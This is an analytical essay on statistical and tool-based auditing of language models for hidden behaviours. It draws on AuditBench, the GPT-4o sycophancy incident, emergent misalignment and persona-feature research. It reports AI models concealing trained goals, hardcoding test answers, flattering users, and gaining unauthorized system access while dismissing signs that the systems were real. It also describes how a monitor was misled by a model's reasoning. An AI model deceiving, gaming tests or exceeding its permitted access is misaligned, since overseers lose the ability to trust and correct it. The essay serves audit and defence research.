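In July 2025, Anthropic described three AI agents that audit other models, each with a different task. The investigator agent searches for anything wrong with a model, using conversations, training data and interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams had found this goal in an earlier challenge.

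The investigator found the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. Someone would still have to recognize the correct answer among the wrong ones.

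The evaluation agent starts with the name of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and builds a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The gap between the 13% and 88% success rates can't be used to estimate how much naming a hypothesis helps, because the rates come from different tasks. The investigator had to identify a goal among countless possibilities, while the evaluation agent had to write a test that separates two groups of models, which is much easier to do by luck. The models also differed, and the hidden-goal model was deliberately difficult. Anthropic's researchers had used that model while developing the investigator, so the investigator's success rate may not carry over to models it hasn't seen.

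The third agent shows how much the success rate depends on what counts as success. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for any concerning behaviour, without being told what to expect. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, compared with the investigator's 13%. But it produces many possibly concerning transcripts that a person has to review. An open-ended search can have high power if a reviewer then screens out its false alarms.

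### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues kept the task constant and varied the tools. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, always had ordinary chat access to the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each of the 56 models and counted a run as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

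| Tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

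The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. The second tool has it write the user's next message, and the third makes it begin its answer with words the agent supplies. All three take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to keep its secret. They helped only when a second language model generated the prompts, 20 or 100 at a time. One call then returns up to 100 responses, and tool output doesn't count toward the agent's 25,000-token budget. Agents with these tools could therefore see far more data, which probably accounts for part of their advantage.

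The tools that read or change activations gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that explicitly penalized confessions. With the milder method, the activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents, but made almost no difference on models trained with conversations. With the harsher method, they lowered success by 3.5 points on models trained with documents and 3.8 points on models trained with conversations. On the most difficult models, those trained with conversations and the harsher method, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

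SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where they clearly helped. The model voiced scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. On generic prompts, the SAE's output contained features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. This is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind. Other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in up to 15 of 16 runs.

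The researchers picked this case because it was striking, so it needs the same caution as the best of 80 layers. If the SAE had no effect, a split of 1 to 8 or more extreme would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, which gives about 0.4 expected cases among 56 models. The match between the features and the hidden behaviour makes luck a less likely explanation, but one good case is weak evidence of how often SAEs help.

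### Finding the right hypothesis among the leads

Several tools produced relevant evidence but didn't improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason for it is that agents often underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without automatic prompts, the agent never used it.

False leads were another reason. Petri is an automated tool that tests a model for bad behaviour by holding conversations with it. The researchers ran it three times on each of 106 standard scenarios and gave the agent the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts for each model. The agent's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The transcripts helped it find a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for a model that withholds information to protect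 animals, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents with chat alone. Half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never considered. Most of Petri's scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, but the hidden behaviours mostly had nothing to do with it. Steering the model toward honesty caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

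These results point to a problem that the statistical theory of multiple testing leaves out. An agent with a fixed budget that uses its questions on self-preservation has fewer left for animal welfare, so early false alarms can reduce the power of an open-ended search as well as add false findings. In a search over 32,768 features, by contrast, testing the wrong ones does not prevent anyone from testing the right one.

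Agents also failed when they had good evidence. One model cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases, and the SAE's output for it included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. For another model, Petri's summaries described it becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agents interpreted this as sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, while generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard. With the SAE, they write, agents had to work out which of many features mattered without knowing what to look for.

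The researchers designed two evaluations around this distinction, both without the investigating agent. In the first, a language model sees a tool's output and has to guess the hidden behaviour. In the second, a language model is given the true behaviour and judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The second evaluation measures the quality of the evidence separately from the difficulty of thinking of the hypothesis.

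This is close to the ideal comparison between an unnamed and a named target, but it lacks a control. The judge always receives the true behaviour, so the evaluation measures how often the judge accepts a correct hypothesis but not how often it would accept a false one. A judge that found support for everything would get a perfect score. To measure the false-positive rate, the researchers could give the judge the hidden behaviour of a different model and count how often it reports strong evidence.

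The agent's scoring is similarly lenient. The agent can submit nine wrong guesses without penalty, so even a successful run may have a false discovery rate of 90%. The agent's output is best treated as a short list of hypotheses to test.

### When the claim is stated but the tools don't help

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether tools that read activations are more useful once someone else supplies the hypothesis, and found no benefit. A benefit would be expected if generating the hypothesis is the hard part. The paper introduced CHIVE, a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models and investigates its causes by editing the prompt.

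In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrongly claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the code otherwise unchanged, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were evidently responsible.

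Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Even the false claims were plausible, since the investigating agent had thought them worth testing. Another AI agent, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true.

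Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text. The third tool was an SAE. The researchers chose these tools because they had helped auditors find hidden behaviours in earlier studies. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROCs were:

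| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could make ten calls or read twice as many tokens per call. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no improvement.

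The predictors did use what the tools returned, but it rarely stated the causal link that each claim made between something in the prompt and something in the response. The tools' outputs usually described both of those things, which the predictor could already see in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims, and it found an explicit statement of the causal link for three of them, or 0.6%. Checking the descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of only the tokens the predictor had picked, raised this to 1.2%.

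Weaker hints were common. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A hint therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6, compared with 16 in the earlier example of a single well-powered test. The tool contributes less than this factor implies, because the hints mostly repeated what was in the conversation. Adding them to a prediction based on the conversation alone raised the AUROC by 0.001.

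A tool can also lead a predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had produced the name on its own and that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor that saw only the conversation leaned toward the right answer. More generally, the autoencoder pushed predictions toward "no effect", which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

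Naming the hypothesis didn't help because it removes the need to search but can't make an uninformative measurement informative. The three tools detect what a model represents, but the claims were about what causes its behaviour, and testing that requires an intervention. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictors from intervening because that would have revealed the answer.

The prompt edits are also targeted tests, and very powerful ones. If the names of randomNum's inputs made no difference, a drop from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30 would have a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. So the study is evidence against using activation readings to test causal claims, but not against testing named hypotheses in general.

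Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why the same tools had worked on models with implanted behaviours. Fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose can leave conspicuous traces in its activations, which also show up when researchers compare the model before and after fine-tuning. An auditor can then look for any concept that is active without appearing in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

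The study only approximates the cases in which Anthropic uses such tools on its own models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that those cases often involve more sophisticated behaviour and questions about what the model believed, such as whether it knew that its code concealed misconduct. The tools may be better at detecting such states than at explaining a coding mistake. But a statement like "the model considered its bypass of permissions legitimate" is reassuring mainly if it implies that the model would not have bypassed them had it thought this illegitimate, which is again a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools' outputs as only suggestive.

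### How hard is it to think of the right hypothesis?

Karvonen and colleagues disagree that generating hypotheses is usually the bottleneck. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated some of the prompts in its training data into English but not the responses. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and often the first.

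Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, so their wording may have hinted at them. The researchers expect that a leading model could name the approximate cause of almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, testing all the guesses with a Bonferroni correction would take only 1.9 to 2.8 times as much data as testing the right one alone.

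Despite appearances, this is compatible with the AuditBench results, because the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues start with a behaviour that someone has already noticed and look for its cause, whereas the AuditBench agents have to discover the behaviour. Ten guesses about why a model answered in Russian are likely to include the reason, but ten guesses about what might be wrong with a model that has behaved normally so far can easily all be wrong, as they were in nearly two thirds of the runs with chat alone.

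## What a targeted audit misses

The chance that an audit catches a failure is its *coverage*, the probability that the failure is among those the audit could detect, multiplied by its power, the probability of detecting the failure if it is among them. A known template or a short list of candidates raises the power, but neither helps with a failure that nobody thought to test for.

### Coverage times power

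Suppose an auditor's list covers 60% of the failures a model might have, weighted by how likely they are, and each test on the list has 95% power. The targeted audit would then find 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of failures. An open-ended search might cover 95% of failures but have only 30% power, a little below the success rate of the AuditBench agents that had only chat access. It would find 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of failures. The targeted audit does better if its list covers more than 0.285/0.95 = 30% of failures.

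Even when the list catches more failures than the search, the search is still useful. If the search can reach everything on the list, it catches 28.5% of all failures, including 10.5 percentage points from failures the list doesn't cover. Improving tests that are already this powerful also achieves little. Raising their power from 95% to 99% catches another 2.4% of failures, while adding one test for a further 5% of failures catches another 4.75%.

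A clean result on every listed test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of having one serious failure, and that a sound model always passes. After a clean audit, the chance of a failure is

$$\frac{0.20\times 0.43}{0.20\times 0.43+0.80}\approx 9.7\%,$$

where 0.43 is the probability that the audit misses a failure. With perfect tests it would still be 9.1%. The chance of an unlisted failure was 8% before the audit and is now about 9%, because the audit has ruled out some of the alternatives. If listed and unlisted failures occur independently, that chance stays at 8% however many tests the model passes. It falls only if models with unlisted failures tend to have listed ones too.

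Auditors can measure power by planting failures in a model and counting how many they find. They can't measure coverage this way, because that would require a complete list of possible failures. An auditor may therefore know that an audit's power is 95% without knowing whether the hypotheses it tests cover 60% of failures or 20%. At 20% coverage, the audit would catch only 19% of failures.

### An update that passed its tests

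On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

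OpenAI had tested the model's personality, general usefulness, and abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding. It had also run safety evaluations, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial (an A/B test) seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Sycophancy may even have improved the results of the user trial, since people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

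OpenAI also ran a small open-ended search by having experienced staff talk to the model without a fixed script. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The impressions were hard to weigh partly because they came without an error rate. Unless someone had recorded how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, OpenAI couldn't know how much their unease should count.

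By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Sycophancy was a familiar failure. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the release process. An audit can therefore leave out a failure that the auditors already know about. This kind of gap is the easiest to close, and OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations.

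A second gap was in how OpenAI had tested the update's several changes, which included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing the changes one at a time could not have detected a failure that came from combining them.

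### A failure that nobody predicted

Emergent misalignment was much harder to list in advance. This is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after developers train a model on a narrow task. Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI came across it while studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They had trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as "bold", although the training data didn't contain the word "risk".

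Another experiment tested whether a model trained to write insecure code would describe its code as insecure. Jan Betley writes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, his account of the discovery, that the experiment was a low priority and had already failed once because OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file. He removed suspicious-looking examples until the system accepted the file. The resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

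Betley also asked the model how aligned it was with human values, though this was not the point of the experiment. It rated itself 40 out of 100. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, measured the effect more carefully. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions and no comment on the security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. The effect did not appear when the solutions were secure,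 or when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code.

A standard safety test that checks only for compliance with harmful requests would probably have missed this model's expressed desire to enslave humanity. Models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, as this one did when asked about napalm. Models that the researchers trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly misaligned.

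The open-ended search succeeded partly by luck. With the question's final wording, only about 5% of answers were misaligned, so ten samples would have had about a 40% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance would have required 59. Betley recalls sampling far fewer than 100. The effect was also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter moderation system might have hidden it completely.

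Experts would probably not have put emergent misalignment on a list of hypotheses to test. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict it. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted it either.

The discovery does offer some support for testing a list, though, because separate failures can have a common cause. When they do, a test for one is also evidence about the others. An auditor who had tested this model's code for security holes would have found them more than 80% of the time, and could have taken that as a reason to look further. Once researchers had named the failure, they could also look for it inside models. Betley and colleagues recount that within months, others had identified directions in the activations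 that control it, and an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" that training on insecure code strengthens.

### Familiar failures in untested conditions

An audit can also test for the right failure under conditions that don't produce it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that the systems were real.

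Anthropic had observed milder forms of both problems before and does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such tests and expects other gaps remain.

An auditor who tests 50 kinds of failure under every combination of five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the task is solvable, needs 50 × 2⁵ = 1,600 tests. The Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the data needed for each test only to about 3.8 times what a single test would need on its own. The greater difficulty is in building 1,600 realistic scenarios and thinking of the right five conditions.

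The search for the incidents was also incomplete at first. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, it found a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

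A targeted audit can also miss a failure on its list if its test for that failure has low power. One of Anthropic's monitors is meant partly to catch unusually reckless actions, but when Anthropic tried it on the most serious incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

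### Estimating what a search has not found

The results of an open-ended search contain some information about what it has missed. Suppose an auditor has collected 40 confirmed incidents and sorted them by kind. Five kinds occurred 15, 10, 6, 3 and 2 times, and four others occurred once each. The *Good–Turing rule* estimates the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind as

$$\frac{\text{findings whose kind occurred only once}}{\text{all findings}}=\frac{4}{40}=10\%.$$

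Alan Turing devised the rule during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

To see why it works, set aside each of the 40 incidents in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 39. For four of them it doesn't, so those four would have been new discoveries if they had come last. More formally, suppose that each incident is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$. The probability that this kind occurs exactly once among $n$ incidents is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding up all the kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

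$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},$$

which is the expected probability that an incident is of a kind absent from the $n-1$ before it.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. In this example, its standard error is about 6 percentage points. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the incidents. Splitting the 15 incidents of the most common kind into 15 separate kinds would raise it from 10% to almost 48%. The incidents also have to be independent, so ten incidents from one prompt template shouldn't count as ten separate incidents.

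The same rule can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear in deployment. If the 40 incidents came from 100,000 independently sampled conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is about 4 in 100,000. A service with a million similar conversations a day could expect about 40 such failures on the first day. The rule doesn't estimate how many different kinds these would be or how serious they are.

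The rule also can't count failures that the search could never trigger. Suppose an auditor tests a sleeper agent whose trigger is the year 2024, but every prompt in the search is dated 2023. The failure then has $p_i=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. After a million conversations, the auditor may have seen every other kind of failure many times and get an estimate of zero. That estimate would be right for another million prompts dated 2023 but useless for prompts dated 2024. Emergent misalignment can be hidden in the same way. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

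An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling real conversations from deployment, so that the audit covers the same distribution of inputs the model receives in use. But that means waiting for failures to happen, and a rare trigger may not appear in the sample. The auditor also has to recognize a failure to count it, so the estimate leaves out any lie that fools the auditor.

### Detecting departures from normal

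Someone who favours targeted tests could reply that an auditor can test even for failures nobody has named. The auditor can measure a model's activations when it behaves well, then flag any that depart from that pattern. The hypothesis "this activation is abnormal" is specific enough to state in advance, although it doesn't name a failure.

A common method applies the omnibus test to one prompt at a time. The auditor runs the model on trusted prompts, where its behaviour is known to be good, to estimate the mean and covariance of normal activations. The auditor then scores each new activation by its squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which is its squared distance from that mean after rescaling to make the noise white. Other trusted prompts are used to set the alarm threshold.

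Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this method along with many others. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The subjects included arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers. The researchers then tested the detectors on hard questions with other names of both types, so every test prompt was somewhat unfamiliar.

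The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. If the scores are Gaussian, a detector with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch about 15% of anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate. If it covered 95% of failures, it would catch about 14% of all failures from a single prompt each. A list of tests with 95% power would need to cover only 15% of failures to match that.

Detection varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On the populations of cities, the average across all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than chance, even though Llama had learned to use the faulty rule there. Trying another detector often didn't help, because most methods based on activations succeeded and failed on the same subjects. For example, the Mahalanobis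 results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a method that counts SAE features never active on the trusted prompts.

The researchers also tried a probe based on a rough hypothesis and trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, well below the score for Mahalanobis distance. In practice, a search without a template can therefore beat one with a badly chosen template.

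Detection improved on average when the detector could also use the unlabelled test prompts. The best method of this type uses directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, and it reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in these test sets, and they would add far less variance in deployment, where they may be 1 in 10,000.

The main weakness of anomaly detection is that harmless but unfamiliar inputs also trigger it. The earlier omnibus test in 4,096 dimensions had a 5% false alarm rate when its threshold was 149 above the average squared distance. Suppose deception shifts the activations by 5 noise units and an unfamiliar but innocent topic shifts them by 20. Deception then adds 25 to the average squared distance, while the topic adds 400. The test flags about 9% of deceptive prompts on familiar topics and more than 99% of honest prompts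 on the new one.

Johnston and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their data, where all the good prompts used the name Alice and all the others used Bob. A detector could do well just by noticing that a prompt didn't say Alice. When they added more names, detection on Mistral stayed the same or got worse for every subject but one, often much worse. Some of the earlier success had evidently come from detecting an unfamiliar but harmless name.

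In the science dataset, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. This accident meant that nearly all the test questions differed from the trusted ones for an innocent reason. The average AUROC on these questions was 0.524 for Mistral, although detection on that model worked well for the population questions, which had the same kind of shift.

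An auditor can reduce false alarms by including more topics, languages and formats in the trusted data. But someone has to confirm that the model behaved well on all of it, because the detector treats any failure in the trusted data as normal. The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic in ordinary conversations, so a detector fitted to those conversations would probably not have flagged them. Fitting it to the previous version's activations would avoid this problem, but then any harmless change in the update could also cause a false alarm.

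## Exploring first and confirming afterwards

An auditor without a good hypothesis can find one through open-ended search and then test it like any other specific hypothesis, provided the test uses held-out data. Testing it on the data that suggested it would be circular. The auditor therefore splits the data in two and explores the first part in any way, including ranking features, browsing plots and following hunches. The auditor then fixes a short list of candidates, the expected sign of each effect, the prompts and the measure of success, and tests only those candidates on the second part.

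The correction in the second stage covers only the candidates on the short list. A feature's luck in the first part of the data doesn't affect its score in the second, so it doesn't matter how many features the search went through or whether the auditor can describe the search.

### What two stages cost

Suppose one of 32,768 SAE features responds to deception, and we measure the amount of data by $N\Delta^2$, the number of observations times the squared effect. Testing all the features in a single pass with a Bonferroni correction requires an $N\Delta^2$ of about 30.4 for 80% power.

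In the two-stage design, the auditor first keeps the 20 features with the highest scores. By chance alone, about 20 irrelevant features score above 3.23 standard errors, so the real feature must score above roughly that level to make the list. Doing so with 80% probability requires (3.23 + 0.84)² ≈ 16.6. In the second stage, the auditor tests each of the 20 candidates at a significance level of 0.05/20, a threshold of 2.81 standard errors, and 80% power requires (2.81 + 0.84)² ≈ 13.3. The total of 29.9 is slightly less than the single pass requires, but the probability that the real feature passes both stages is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

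| Design | Data needed ($N\Delta^2$) | Overall power |
|---|---|---|
| One corrected pass | 25.3 | 64% |
| Two stages with 80% power each | 16.6 + 13.3 = 29.9 | 64% |
| One corrected pass | 30.4 | 80% |
| Two stages with 89% power each | 20.1 + 16.5 = 36.6 | 80% |

At equal power, testing in two stages requires about a fifth more data than testing in one. For an effect of $\Delta = 0.5$, it requires 146 observations instead of 122. The extra data is needed because the final test ignores the first-stage data. If both stages measure the same thing, the auditor can avoid most of this loss by using two thirds of the data in the first stage, then testing the 20 survivors on all the data against the full threshold of 4.67. With a total of $30.4/\Delta^2$ observations, or 122 in this example, this gives about 78% power.

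Exploring first and confirming afterwards mainly reduces the time and compute spent on testing. If a person needs ten minutes to review a feature, reviewing 32,768 of them takes about 5,500 hours and reviewing 20 takes a little over three. Testing fewer features also saves compute on interventions, which require running the model again for every feature. An auditor with few examples of the failure and a quick test should therefore test every feature in one pass, corrected for multiple comparisons. Two stages are better when the decisive test takes a lot of time or compute.

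### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a search of this kind to explain emergent misalignment. They trained versions of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. To compare the models before and after this training, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features for the model's middle layer. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.

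In the second stage, the researchers steered the original GPT-4o by adding each feature's direction to its activations, and had another model grade the answers. They steered with all 1,000 features at one fixed strength, then took the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each. For each of these, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The final list had ten features. Steering with all 2.1 million features would have required over 92 million answers, even with one answer per prompt.

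The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Steering with it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. The other nine features reached between 6% and 43%, and several of them concerned sarcasm. For comparison, the models trained on obviously or subtly bad advice gave misaligned answers 56% to 71% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the trained models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

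The confirmation measured the features' final effects on new answers, but to the same 44 prompts used to rank the features and pick the best ones. Chance can hardly explain a rise from 0 to 57%, and a high rank due to chance wouldn't by itself make steering work. But the features with 6% effects were selected from 1,000, so their effects might well be smaller on a fresh set of prompts.

Some of the other evidence came from models the researchers hadn't used to rank the features. They had ranked them using only the models trained on insecure code and obviously bad advice, but the toxic persona's activation also separated the models trained on subtly bad advice from those trained on good advice. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation but was more deceptive than a comparison model.

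Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. Someone had already discovered the behaviour, a model could grade it, and a set of prompts reliably produced it. To see how much the first stage depended on those prompts, they repeated the ranking using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten final features dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor could therefore have found the main candidate features without knowing about the failure beforehand, but would still have needed some way to recognize a misaligned answer in the steering stage.

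### What a cheap first stage overlooks

The second stage can't test a feature that the first stage discards, so the ranking has to be related to what the auditor will test. In the persona study, the researchers ranked features by how much their activation changed, but they wanted to know what caused the behaviour.

Two of them later tried a ranking closer to that question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Measuring this exactly would mean removing one feature at a time and running the model again. They approximated it for all features at once with

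$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ shows how the answer's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) responds to small changes in the activation. The score is high if the feature is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable.

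They calculated the difference in this score between misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompt, averaged it over 35 pairs, and took the top 100 features. This method found more features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than taking the top 100 by change in activation did. It also needs only one model, though it requires examples of the bad behaviour.

The original ranking had another limitation. It kept only features that became more active, so no amount of extra data would have helped it find those that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes applying the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature with the largest drop seems to represent the model's usual assistant persona. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of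 answers incoherent.

A replication on open models suggests that, even among features that rose, the size of the change is a poor guide to a feature's effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took the 200 features that rose most for each of three training topics in each of four models. From the features' descriptions, they chose 126 in total that sounded relevant, such as those about manipulation or jailbreaks. Steering with 25 of the 126 (20%) caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced it in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training itself. A feature's rank by size of increase did not correlate with its effect when steered.

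Vetter and colleagues also ran a control that the OpenAI study lacked at this step, steering three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool of 200. At their best strength, the random features produced misalignment in at most 0.2% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Most of the useful filtering therefore came from reading the descriptions, even though descriptions had often led to the wrong feature in the tests on 500 named concepts. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features because the researchers tried more strengths for promising ones.

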